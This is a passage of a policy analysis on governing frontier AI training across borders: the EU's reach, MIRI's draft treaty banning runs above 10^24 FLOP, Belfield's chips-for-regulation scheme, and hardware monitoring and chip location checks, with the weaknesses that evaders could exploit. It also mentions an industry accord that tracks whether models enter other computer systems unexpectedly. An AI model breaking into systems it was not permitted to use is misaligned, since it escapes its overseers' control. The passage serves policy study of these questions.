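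European rules may also change the model that everyone else gets. A company can switch off a chatbot feature for Europeans fairly cheaply, but training a second frontier model without the works that European owners have reserved would cost a great deal, so it might prefer to use one set of training data everywhere. If so, a Berlin photographer's notice reserving their work would affect a model used in Brazil. That would be good for the photographer, but Brazilians would be affected by a rule they had no part in making.

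This argument covers only the rules of the market in question. A developer may still move to get a faster grid connection, avoid an American chip restriction or copy books under a more permissive law. Europe can cancel those advantages only if its rules attach conditions to them.

Critics of the broad reading of recital 106 can object that Europe should not regulate how an American company copies pictures in Texas. The usual reply is that the company is free to stay out of Europe. Countries already set conditions on how imported goods are made abroad. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted in principle that the United States could bar shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. They found that it had applied the rule unfairly, but accepted a revised version in 2001.

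The shrimp case helps Europe, but the judges stressed that the turtles were endangered and migrated through American waters. A photographer's wish to opt out of AI training is a weaker public interest, though her connection to Europe is clear if she works in Berlin. Europe's case is weaker still when its rule protects an American photographer from an American developer. Leaving would also be costly for a company that has spent years building a European business. These are reasons for Europe to keep its conditions modest, especially if every large market adds its own.

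Enforcement is probably the more serious difficulty. The Commission cannot search a data centre in Texas, and a published summary will not show whether a developer ignored one notice among millions. The Commission can still fine a company like Google or Microsoft, which has European offices and customers. A developer without either can ignore a fine, and if it has published its weights, an order to withdraw the model will not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

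An early example under data protection law involved the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Italian regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores. But anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model on their own computer.

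## Proposed cross-border limits and how they would be checked

European rules can keep a model out of the European market, but they don't stop anyone from training it. The American rule on rented chips restricts who may train models more than how much training they may do. Several researchers have proposed agreements that would limit training wherever it takes place, but none is close to adoption. Governments and AI companies have offered much less, mostly testing, audits and warnings about accidents.

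### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building such AI until people know how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

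Their draft sets these limits on the size of a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

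The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of the one in the Diffusion Rule. The 20,000 H100s in the Malaysian example would reach it in about 35 hours. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous system.

Scher and colleagues also expect training to become more efficient. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Without that restriction, the treaty would have to keep lowering its limit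 until it covered ordinary computers.

The treaty would let any member country host training, but every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and opened to inspectors. Inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an international airport. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would later need permission to transfer chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take private chips for public use if it compensated their owners.

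Sixteen H100s seem few enough to leave alone. Under the earlier assumptions, they would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues say such a cluster would reach 10^22 in around a week, but that assumes it runs at close to its full 16-bit speed. At 40% of that speed, it would take eighteen days. But the same cluster could reach the 10^23 limit on further training in six months. The draft therefore limits new models more effectively than changes to existing ones, and developers had already released the weights of many powerful models by mid-2025.

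The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, where each would have a veto. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement, like the one under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the underlying treaty.

They want nearly every other state to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and would impose sanctions if that failed. As a last resort, they could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. A member that discovered a banned run on its own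 territory would have to halt and report it.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a less drastic arrangement. The title refers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have given up any right to nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects their nuclear facilities. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, borrowed from both to design four institutions:

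1. National rules for frontier training runs, for which he takes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard. Developers would notify the government in advance and might eventually need its approval.
2. An International AI Agency to bring these national rules into line and check that governments enforce them.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules.
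4. A joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training.

Belfield sets no maximum size for training runs. If Malaysia had a certified regulator, it could import chips and host a run of 10^26 FLOP or more, provided the regulator judged the risk acceptable. The fourth institution would have more influence on where training happens, because it could eventually concentrate frontier training in a few heavily guarded facilities in the United States and allied countries.

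Malaysia might prefer certification to its present position, in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the terms and can change them overnight. An international agency could apply one published standard to both Malaysia and Japan. But supplier states would still have to refuse chips to countries that failed to meet it, including friendly ones with money to spend.

Belfield thinks they would have the leverage to do it. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports.

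His first institution has had a setback since he wrote. The Biden administration ordered developers to report their largest training runs, but the requirement lasted fifteen months. Another executive order revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### Agreements without a treaty

The main countries in the AI chip supply chain could also act without a new agency or the host countries' consent. A club of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would cover most of the chip designs, the leading factory, the memory and the most important manufacturing equipment. Its members could agree to withhold chips from any host outside the club that refused inspections or allowed training above a certain size.

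The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the obvious precedent. It formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and its members apply common guidelines through their own export licences. Countries have also coordinated to some extent on chips. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after talks with the United States.

A club would be harder to defy than the United States alone, because a host could not get the missing part from Japan or South Korea instead. It would also be easier to start than a treaty. But most frontier training takes place in the United States, so a club that restricted only outsiders would leave most of it unrestricted. To limit total training, members would have to accept the same rule at home. China would presumably stay out and might sell chips to hosts the club had refused.

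A looser option is for governments to pass matching laws and enforce them separately. The EU and California already measure training compute in FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report serious safety incidents, and requires the larger developers to publish safety plans. Neither the EU nor California caps the size of a training run, but matching caps in the US, the EU and China could have much the same effect as a treaty.

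The Financial Action Task Force shows how such a system can gain force. It sets anti-money-laundering standards that governments write into their own laws, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. An AI equivalent could tell chip suppliers and customers which host countries lacked proper rules. A government could still repeal its law whenever it felt it was falling behind, and other governments could do little except criticise it, restrict trade or repeal their own laws.

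| Proposal | Limit on amount | Limit on location | Members | Treatment of outsiders | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Declared sites in member states | United States and China first, then nearly everyone | No chips, then sanctions | Halt to the run, then pressure and possibly disruption |
| Belfield | No cap, but regulators may refuse a run | Countries with certified rules | Any state that meets the standard | No advanced chips | Halt to the run, penalties for companies, loss of chip imports |
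| Supplier club | Whatever members agree | Hosts that accept the club's terms | States that control chips or the means to make them | No chips unless they comply | An end to further supplies |
| Matching laws | Whatever each legislature adopts | None, unless the laws add one | Any willing government | Possible loss of market access | National penalties on companies |

### What companies and governments have offered

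An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. A slower pace does not by itself limit how large training runs are or where they take place. A developer could slow down by testing each model for longer and still make the next training run ten times larger.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to advance, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company could learn about a training run before it started, which most governments cannot do today, but their presence would not limit its size. The second step would come closest to limiting the amount of training, if companies agreed on how much computing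 power to use, but American competition law might make that hard without government approval. The first two steps would work much the same way in Texas or Abu Dhabi, so any limit on location would have to come from cooperation between governments.

American companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones cover how companies supervise their models and whether the models enter other computer systems unexpectedly. They don't cap training or restrict where it happens.

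The United States and China have been discussing AI through their leaders' summits. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

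Bessent said that when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. The understanding concerns the use of finished systems and would allow either army to train as large a model as it liked.

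On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His only clear statement about where AI is trained was a unilateral threat, made at the same press conference, to penalise companies that build data centres abroad.

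The guardrails could still become more definite, but Trump had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's. Trump might prefer an agreement between two governments to a global body, and the executive council in MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China as its only members. NDTV reports that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

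Chips are a harder subject. They did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in the Chinese account, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A limit on training would probably require both governments to disclose how many chips they have and where, but Washington is trying to reduce the number China has, and Beijing is threatening to retaliate. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

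### Power, satellites, records and inspectors

A government that signed any of these agreements would want to know whether the other signatories were complying. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rates how ready each is, and several of the cruder methods already work.

Electricity is the easiest thing to measure from outside. The 20,000 H100s in the Malaysian example draw 14 megawatts, or 336,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which a grid company would certainly notice. Small runs are harder to spot. BLOOM, an open language model completed in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to Ansari, or about 1% as much. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days while drawing about 0.7 megawatts, no more than a large office building might. Power monitoring is therefore much better suited to a limit of 10^26 FLOP than to one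 of 10^24.

An inspector also can't tell from a power meter whether a data centre is training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power readings would lead to a false accusation, which matters a good deal if the penalty is sanctions.

Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and new substations, and infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. This is good evidence that a large data centre exists and gives a rough idea of its capacity, but it reveals little about which chips are inside. The underground sites that the Emirates are considering would be harder to watch from above.

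The operator's own records are more informative. Cloud companies already log which chips a customer rents and for how long, along with their power use and network traffic, because they need this for billing. A bill for 20,000 chips over five months would be hard to explain as anything but a big training run, though a developer that owns its chips has no rental bill. Ansari also reports that software trained on such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers achieved that figure with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

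Inspectors can visit the building, compare serial numbers with a register and ask to see what is running. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous access to the chips, because they doubt that anything less would be reliable. Arms control offers some encouraging precedent. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities worldwide.

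Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends a computing task to chips chosen at random. If a chip that is supposed to be idle doesn't return the result in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing.

Ideally the chips would count their own operations and report the total in a form their owner could not alter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner's software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop a secure version, and four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If that work started in April 2026, it would finish in late 2031 at the earliest and perhaps in 2034. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated,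 which would make it harder to get every producer to include the counter.

Researchers also worry that training spread over many sites would be harder to detect than training in one place.

### How far away is a chip?

Location verification means using technical tools to confirm roughly where a chip is. The simplest method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes.

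Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most half of that time going each way:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the route delays the signal. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply. A radio link could make it look closer by carrying the signal faster than fibre, but no signal can travel faster than light, so the chip must still be within 1,500 kilometres.

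Suppose the server is in Singapore. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be on the Chinese mainland or even on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. That result is valuable to a supplier worried about smuggling to Shanghai. But Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and part of southern Thailand are all within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, so the supplier can't tell from this test alone which country the chip is in. Measurements from several servers would narrow the area. They might still not distinguish Singapore from Johor, because an extra 30 kilometres adds only 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary network traffic can easily add more.

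A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip has moved to China, because the network may be busy. A missing reply could mean that someone has smuggled the chip, switched it off or put it in a secure data centre with no outside connection. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because another machine with a copy could answer in the chip's place.

Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip or what for. If Alibaba rents 10,000 chips in Johor, the check would correctly place all of them in Johor. The method helps against smuggling but not against the remote access that BIS restricted in November, and it can't determine whether a training run has passed 10^24 FLOP.

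### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. Under the bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips have a location mechanism before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be, or that someone had tampered with it.

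Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. The next Congress may be receptive, since an analyst quoted by NDTV expects Democrats to push the administration towards stricter controls on the most advanced chips. Even if the bill became law, it would do little about chips already abroad unless Nvidia could add the mechanism through software.

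Nvidia has shown that locating chips remotely is at least partly possible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer the software first for its Blackwell chips, as an option customers could install to track their own machines.

An optional tool suits an honest operator that wants to reassure its supplier, but a smuggler would not install it. BIS could make the tool more useful by treating chips that never report as suspicious, or by requiring regular reports as a condition of a licence. That would put more work on operators, and some would object to sending information about their computers to an American company.

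Chinese officials already distrust location tracking in chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned American calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. A tool that reports only a rough location is much less intrusive than a remote off switch, but a foreign buyer has to take Nvidia's word, and probably the US government's, that the tool does nothing else.

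### Sovereignty, secrecy and the leaders' advantage

If Malaysia joined MIRI's proposed treaty, a Malaysian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from both an American inspector and a Chinese one, and either could refuse. Malaysia would have no such power over training in Texas or Shanghai, so its government might reasonably say that it was giving up authority over its own data centres to two larger states.

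Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no country can treat it as a domestic matter. This is a good answer if they are right about the danger, but a government that thinks the danger is small will find it much less persuasive. That government could decline to join, since a treaty binds only the states that accept it, but it would then lose access to chips. The threat to disrupt a project on its territory is a more serious problem, because the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

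Hosts like Malaysia already lack full control. A treaty with published rules might give them more certainty, particularly if they had seats on the council. Under Belfield's plan, a state would at least keep its own regulator, although an outside agency would judge the regulator's work.

Companies and armed forces are likely to worry more about secrecy. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors all of its training code and data, and give them copies of the partly trained model on request. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Their safeguards include supervised access, logs of who has seen what and a ban on inspectors taking data off site. These safeguards would make copying harder, but an inspector from a rival country could still remember a method.

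Power readings and tests for idle chips would reveal less, but they provide weaker evidence about what the machines are doing. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, even if the hardware can't prevent it. The IAEA's seals and cameras work on the same principle, allowing inspectors to raise an alarm in time for governments to respond.

The third objection is that a limit would preserve the lead of whoever already has the best models. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let OpenAI and Google keep using models trained with far more. A company in India or Brazil could never legally catch up by training with as much compute. The supplier club has a similar weakness, because the states that withhold chips would also have most of them.

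Scher and colleagues say their treaty would disadvantage the leaders too, and that America would give up its technological lead. This is partly right. American companies would keep their existing models but lose most of the chance to improve them, while others could partly catch up with smaller models and published weights. Investors in the American companies would also lose a great deal of money, since those companies are building data centres for much larger training runs.

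The NPT answered a similar complaint by offering something in return. States without nuclear weapons kept a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Many governments complain that the five have not kept this promise. Belfield's proposed agency would have a duty to promote research and share benefits, as well as to enforce safeguards. For a country like Malaysia, that could mean guaranteed access to chips for running models and a right to use the best models on the same terms as everyone else. Such guarantees would be worth more if the agency controlled some computing power itself instead of relying on the goodwill of American and Chinese companies.

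## Do controls push training to permissive countries?

When a government proposes a rule for large training runs, someone usually objects that developers will just train elsewhere. This is plausible because a run can take place thousands of kilometres from the people who manage it. But training elsewhere can mean sending a single run abroad, building the next data centre there or moving the whole company, and these differ enormously in time and cost.

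### A run, a building or a company

Moving a workload, such as a training run, mostly means copying files. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 27 minutes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, takes up about 60 terabytes and needs around 13 hours. The developer also has to find enough chips to rent, and might spend a couple of weeks getting its software to run reliably on them. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours on H100s, so at an assumed $2.50 an hour, the rent would be about $175 million in either country.

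A data centre takes about two years to go from approval to running chips, by Carnegie's estimates, and almost nobody moves a finished building. The owner could ship the chips, which are most of the value, within weeks if export rules allowed it, but the chips would need a hall with power and cooling at the destination. One shortcut is to take over a site that already has electricity, such as a bitcoin mine. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that listed bitcoin-mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing.

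Only small companies can move quickly. Manus moved within months, but kept few of its Chinese staff. A developer with 3,000 employees might spend $150,000 to relocate each one, or $450 million in total, not including tax bills or the loss of researchers who would rather resign than emigrate. These figures are hypothetical, but reasonable for people whom competitors are trying to hire. The company's former home country may also keep claiming authority over it, as Beijing did over Manus.

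### When moving pays

A developer should move when

savings > cost of moving + expected loss of chips + expected loss of customers + expected loss of security

Each expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the harm it would cause. Security here covers theft of the weights and physical attack.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP in country A, where a new rule requires tests and a licence. Complying would cost $60 million, mostly through delay. Country B has no such rule, and starting the run there would cost $15 million. The developer estimates a 2% chance that the move would lose it customers worth $500 million, and a 1% chance of a security disaster costing $1 billion.

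If the rule binds only inside A, the developer can lawfully avoid it by training in B. If the rule applies wherever the chips go, as the American rule on remote access does, the developer saves money in B only by breaking it. This example assumes a 20% chance that the supplier finds out and cuts the developer off, which would cost the developer $1 billion.

| | Rule binds only inside A | Rule follows the chips |
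|---|---|---|
| Savings | $60 million | $60 million, by evasion |
| Cost of moving the run | $15 million | $15 million |
| Expected loss of customers | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss of security | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss of chips | None | $200 million |
| Result of moving | Gain of $25 million | Loss of $175 million |

The result for the chip-based rule doesn't depend much on the 20% chance of detection. Evasion would lose money on average at any chance above 2.5%, because the developer would gain only $25 million by evading and lose $1 billion if caught. Switching to a supplier outside the rule would add $88 million if inferior chips raised the developer's computing bill by half, which is more than the rule itself costs.

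The calculation is different for a developer that the rule shuts out completely. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy the best chips stands to gain the whole value of the model by training abroad, rather than just saving the cost of some paperwork. It also has less to fear from a supplier that already refuses to sell to it. The data-centre operator is easier to deter. If it earns a 20% margin on the $175 million rental, it makes $35 million, so a 3.5% chance of losing $1 billion through a cut in its own chip supply is enough to cancel out that profit. This helps explain why Washington directs so many of its threats at operators.

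Whether a rule moves a data centre depends more on timing than on the size of the saving. By Carnegie's figures, two years without a 100-megawatt site cost over $1 billion. A rule costing $60 million a year would have to last eighteen years to justify abandoning a working site and waiting for another. But a company already planning to build might choose a country without the rule to save $60 million a year, if it could build equally fast in either place. The effect of a territorial rule would therefore appear in where companies build next, possibly years after the rule began, while existing data centres stayed busy.

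### The moves so far

The earlier cases contain several moves, with different causes:

| Case | What moved | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers renting in Southeast Asia | Training runs | American chip controls |
| Data centres in Johor instead of Singapore | New buildings | Singapore's limits on data centres |
| Manus | A company | Access to foreign investors and buyers, and distance from Beijing |
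| Stargate UAE and Humain | New buildings | Power, capital and political support |
| Luma AI in Saudi Arabia | Mainly inference | Investment from Humain |
| Google in Finland | New buildings | Power and land, and perhaps American permits |

The clearest case of a control moving training is that of Chinese developers, though the evidence comes largely from unnamed sources. It is an unusual example of flight to a permissive country, because the developers went abroad to use chips that American controls had kept from them, not to escape a rule in China. Other motives may have contributed, but without those controls, a developer in Shanghai would have had much less reason to rent chips in Jakarta.

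Johor, in Malaysia, is closer to what the objection predicts. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and from 2022 it approved only limited numbers. Much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor, where data centres could still serve Singapore's customers. A limit in one small country was enough to cause this when a cheaper neighbour was 30 kilometres away, though the limit had nothing to do with the safety of AI models.

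Chip controls delayed data centres in the Gulf until Washington gave permission, rather than pushing training there. Local moratoriums may be pushing some American projects abroad, but a company turned away by one town can also look for a site in another county.

Several threatened departures never happened. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

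None of these cases involves a leading developer moving a frontier run to escape a safety rule. This is limited evidence that such rules don't push training abroad, because no major host has yet imposed a burdensome one that developers could avoid by training across the border. Developers can't avoid the European duties by training abroad, and California's duties are light. Evidence about stricter territorial rules has to come from other industries.

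### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's ledger, and the winners receive new coins. Like training, mining uses chips and electricity to produce something valuable that can be sent abroad over a network. The Chinese government banned mining in May and June 2021, when China had more of it than any other country. The ban is therefore about as close to an experiment as we have on this question.

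The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated where bitcoin mining machines were. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards, and a pool's operator can see roughly where each member's connection comes from. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) used data from four pools that covered about 37% of the world's bitcoin mining power.

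| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

The figures for August 2021 and January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

China had already lost nearly 30 percentage points of its share before the ban, so comparing 2019 with 2022 overstates the ban's effect. But there was a clear break in the summer of 2021. The network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). By 21 December it was back to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. Within eight months, the ban had changed where mining happened, but the total amount had recovered.

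*The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes lorries full of processors crossing the border from China, and Kazakh mining companies overwhelmed by calls from owners who wanted space. Chinese miners were already used to moving. Rauchs found that many took their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every rainy season, when hydropower there was cheap, and that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 season.

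China's reported share of mining then rose from zero in July and August to 22.3% in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped and at first disguised their location with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection seem to come from somewhere else. VPNs probably also explain why the data show 3% of the world's mining in Germany, where the researchers know of no significant activity. If the reported figures are right, the ban cut China's share by a little more than half between April 2021 and January 2022, but the true fall in the first months was probably smaller than the reported one.

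China's underground mining industry has lasted. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of global hashrate in the last quarter of 2025, and Philpot puts it at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, still third in the world. Both estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, so they may not be strictly comparable with the Cambridge series.

Kazakhstan was permissive at first, but power cuts began within months of the cryptocurrency miners' arrival, and the government raised taxes on miners and acted against unregistered ones. It has since rationed their electricity, and Philpot reports that the country is no longer among the top ten for mining. Malaysia and Finland may be growing less permissive too, as they learn how much electricity new data centres need. A developer that moves to avoid one government's rules can't assume that the next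 government's rules will stay the same.

Where the miners went also affected how much harm they did. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) cites Sang and colleagues, who tried to predict how a Chinese ban would affect world emissions. If miners spread out in proportion to the mining already in each country, emissions would fall by 0.2%. If they went where power prices and shipping made mining most profitable, emissions would rise by 4.4%. A government worried about dangerous training runs faces the same uncertainty, since a run that moves to a well-regulated ally is a much smaller problem than one that moves to a country with no inspectors.

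China's ban on Bitcoin mining probably overstates how quickly AI hardware would leave a country that restricted training. Mining machines work independently, so their owner can scatter them among sheds and warehouses, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them. Miners have no customers to reassure and sell an identical product from anywhere, and no country supplying the machines was trying to control where they went. Bitcoin also pays out a roughly fixed number of coins each day, so when Chinese miners switched off, miners elsewhere earned more, which increased the reward for moving machines abroad.

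The comparison with cryptocurrency mining understates the problem in one respect. Most miners had to ship their own machines, while an AI developer can leave its machines behind and rent others. If spare chips are available abroad, it can move a training run there in days.

### Carbon prices and factories

Economists have studied a similar but slower kind of relocation for decades. If Europe makes its factories pay for emissions, production may shift to countries that don't, an effect called carbon leakage. If European emissions fall by 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 27 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 27%.

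Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Economic models, which predict leakage from assumptions about how firms behave, gave an average rate of 27%, but individual estimates ran from −8% to 90%. (A negative rate means that emissions fell abroad too, for instance because clean technology spread.)

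Studies of what companies actually did found less leakage. For international trade, the pooled effect was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.09), which is indistinguishable from zero. The review also found no significant overall shift of emissions to the same company's plants elsewhere, though some studies of China's regional schemes did find one. Investment was the exception, with a pooled effect of 1.07 (interval 0.54 to 1.59), and some studies found the effect stronger in industries that need less capital or can move easily. The investment estimate rests on only four studies, and it isn't a leakage rate, because some of them counted new subsidiaries.

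*Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) uses data on individual firms to estimate how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a company builds there. Firms with energy-intensive technology were more likely to invest outside the European scheme, other things being equal. Chen and colleagues note that the overall effect in this study was small.

By contrast, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study by Colmer and colleagues that compared French manufacturers regulated under a carbon-pricing scheme with similar unregulated ones. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% in the scheme's first phase and 16% in the second, with no detectable fall in output or jobs. So a company can respond to a rule by changing how it works, and an AI developer facing a safety rule might likewise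 find the required tests easier than moving.

This evidence fits the earlier calculations quite well. Companies rarely abandon a working plant over a moderate cost, but they do consider it when choosing where to build the next one. Data centres may respond faster than steelworks, because developers are building many now and replace the chips every few years.

The low figures offer only limited reassurance, though. During most of the period studied, Europe gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so many factories never faced the full carbon price. A carbon price also lets a company pay and carry on, whereas a ban on training runs above a certain size leaves it no lawful way to do the same work at home. And researchers can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody keeps a public register of training runs, so they would have trouble measuring how much AI training had moved.

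In all the models, leakage falls as a scheme covers more of the world, which matters for AI. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10% of global emissions is associated with a leakage rate almost 5 percentage points lower. In one model they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the European effort.

Computing power is far more concentrated than emissions. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of it is in the United States. Moving half of the work done there would take 36% of the world's computing power, but all other countries together have only 28%, most of it already in use. An American rule could therefore push a few training runs abroad fairly quickly, but it could not push out most of them until many more data centres were built there. By contrast, if Malaysia alone adopted a costly rule, its foreign customers could probably all find room elsewhere.

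### The case for common duties on cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the worry that controls will push training to permissive countries. It proposes that companies providing large amounts of computing power act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do against money laundering. A provider would protect the models on its machines, keep records of its largest customers, check who they are and what kind of work they are running, and in some cases cut them off.

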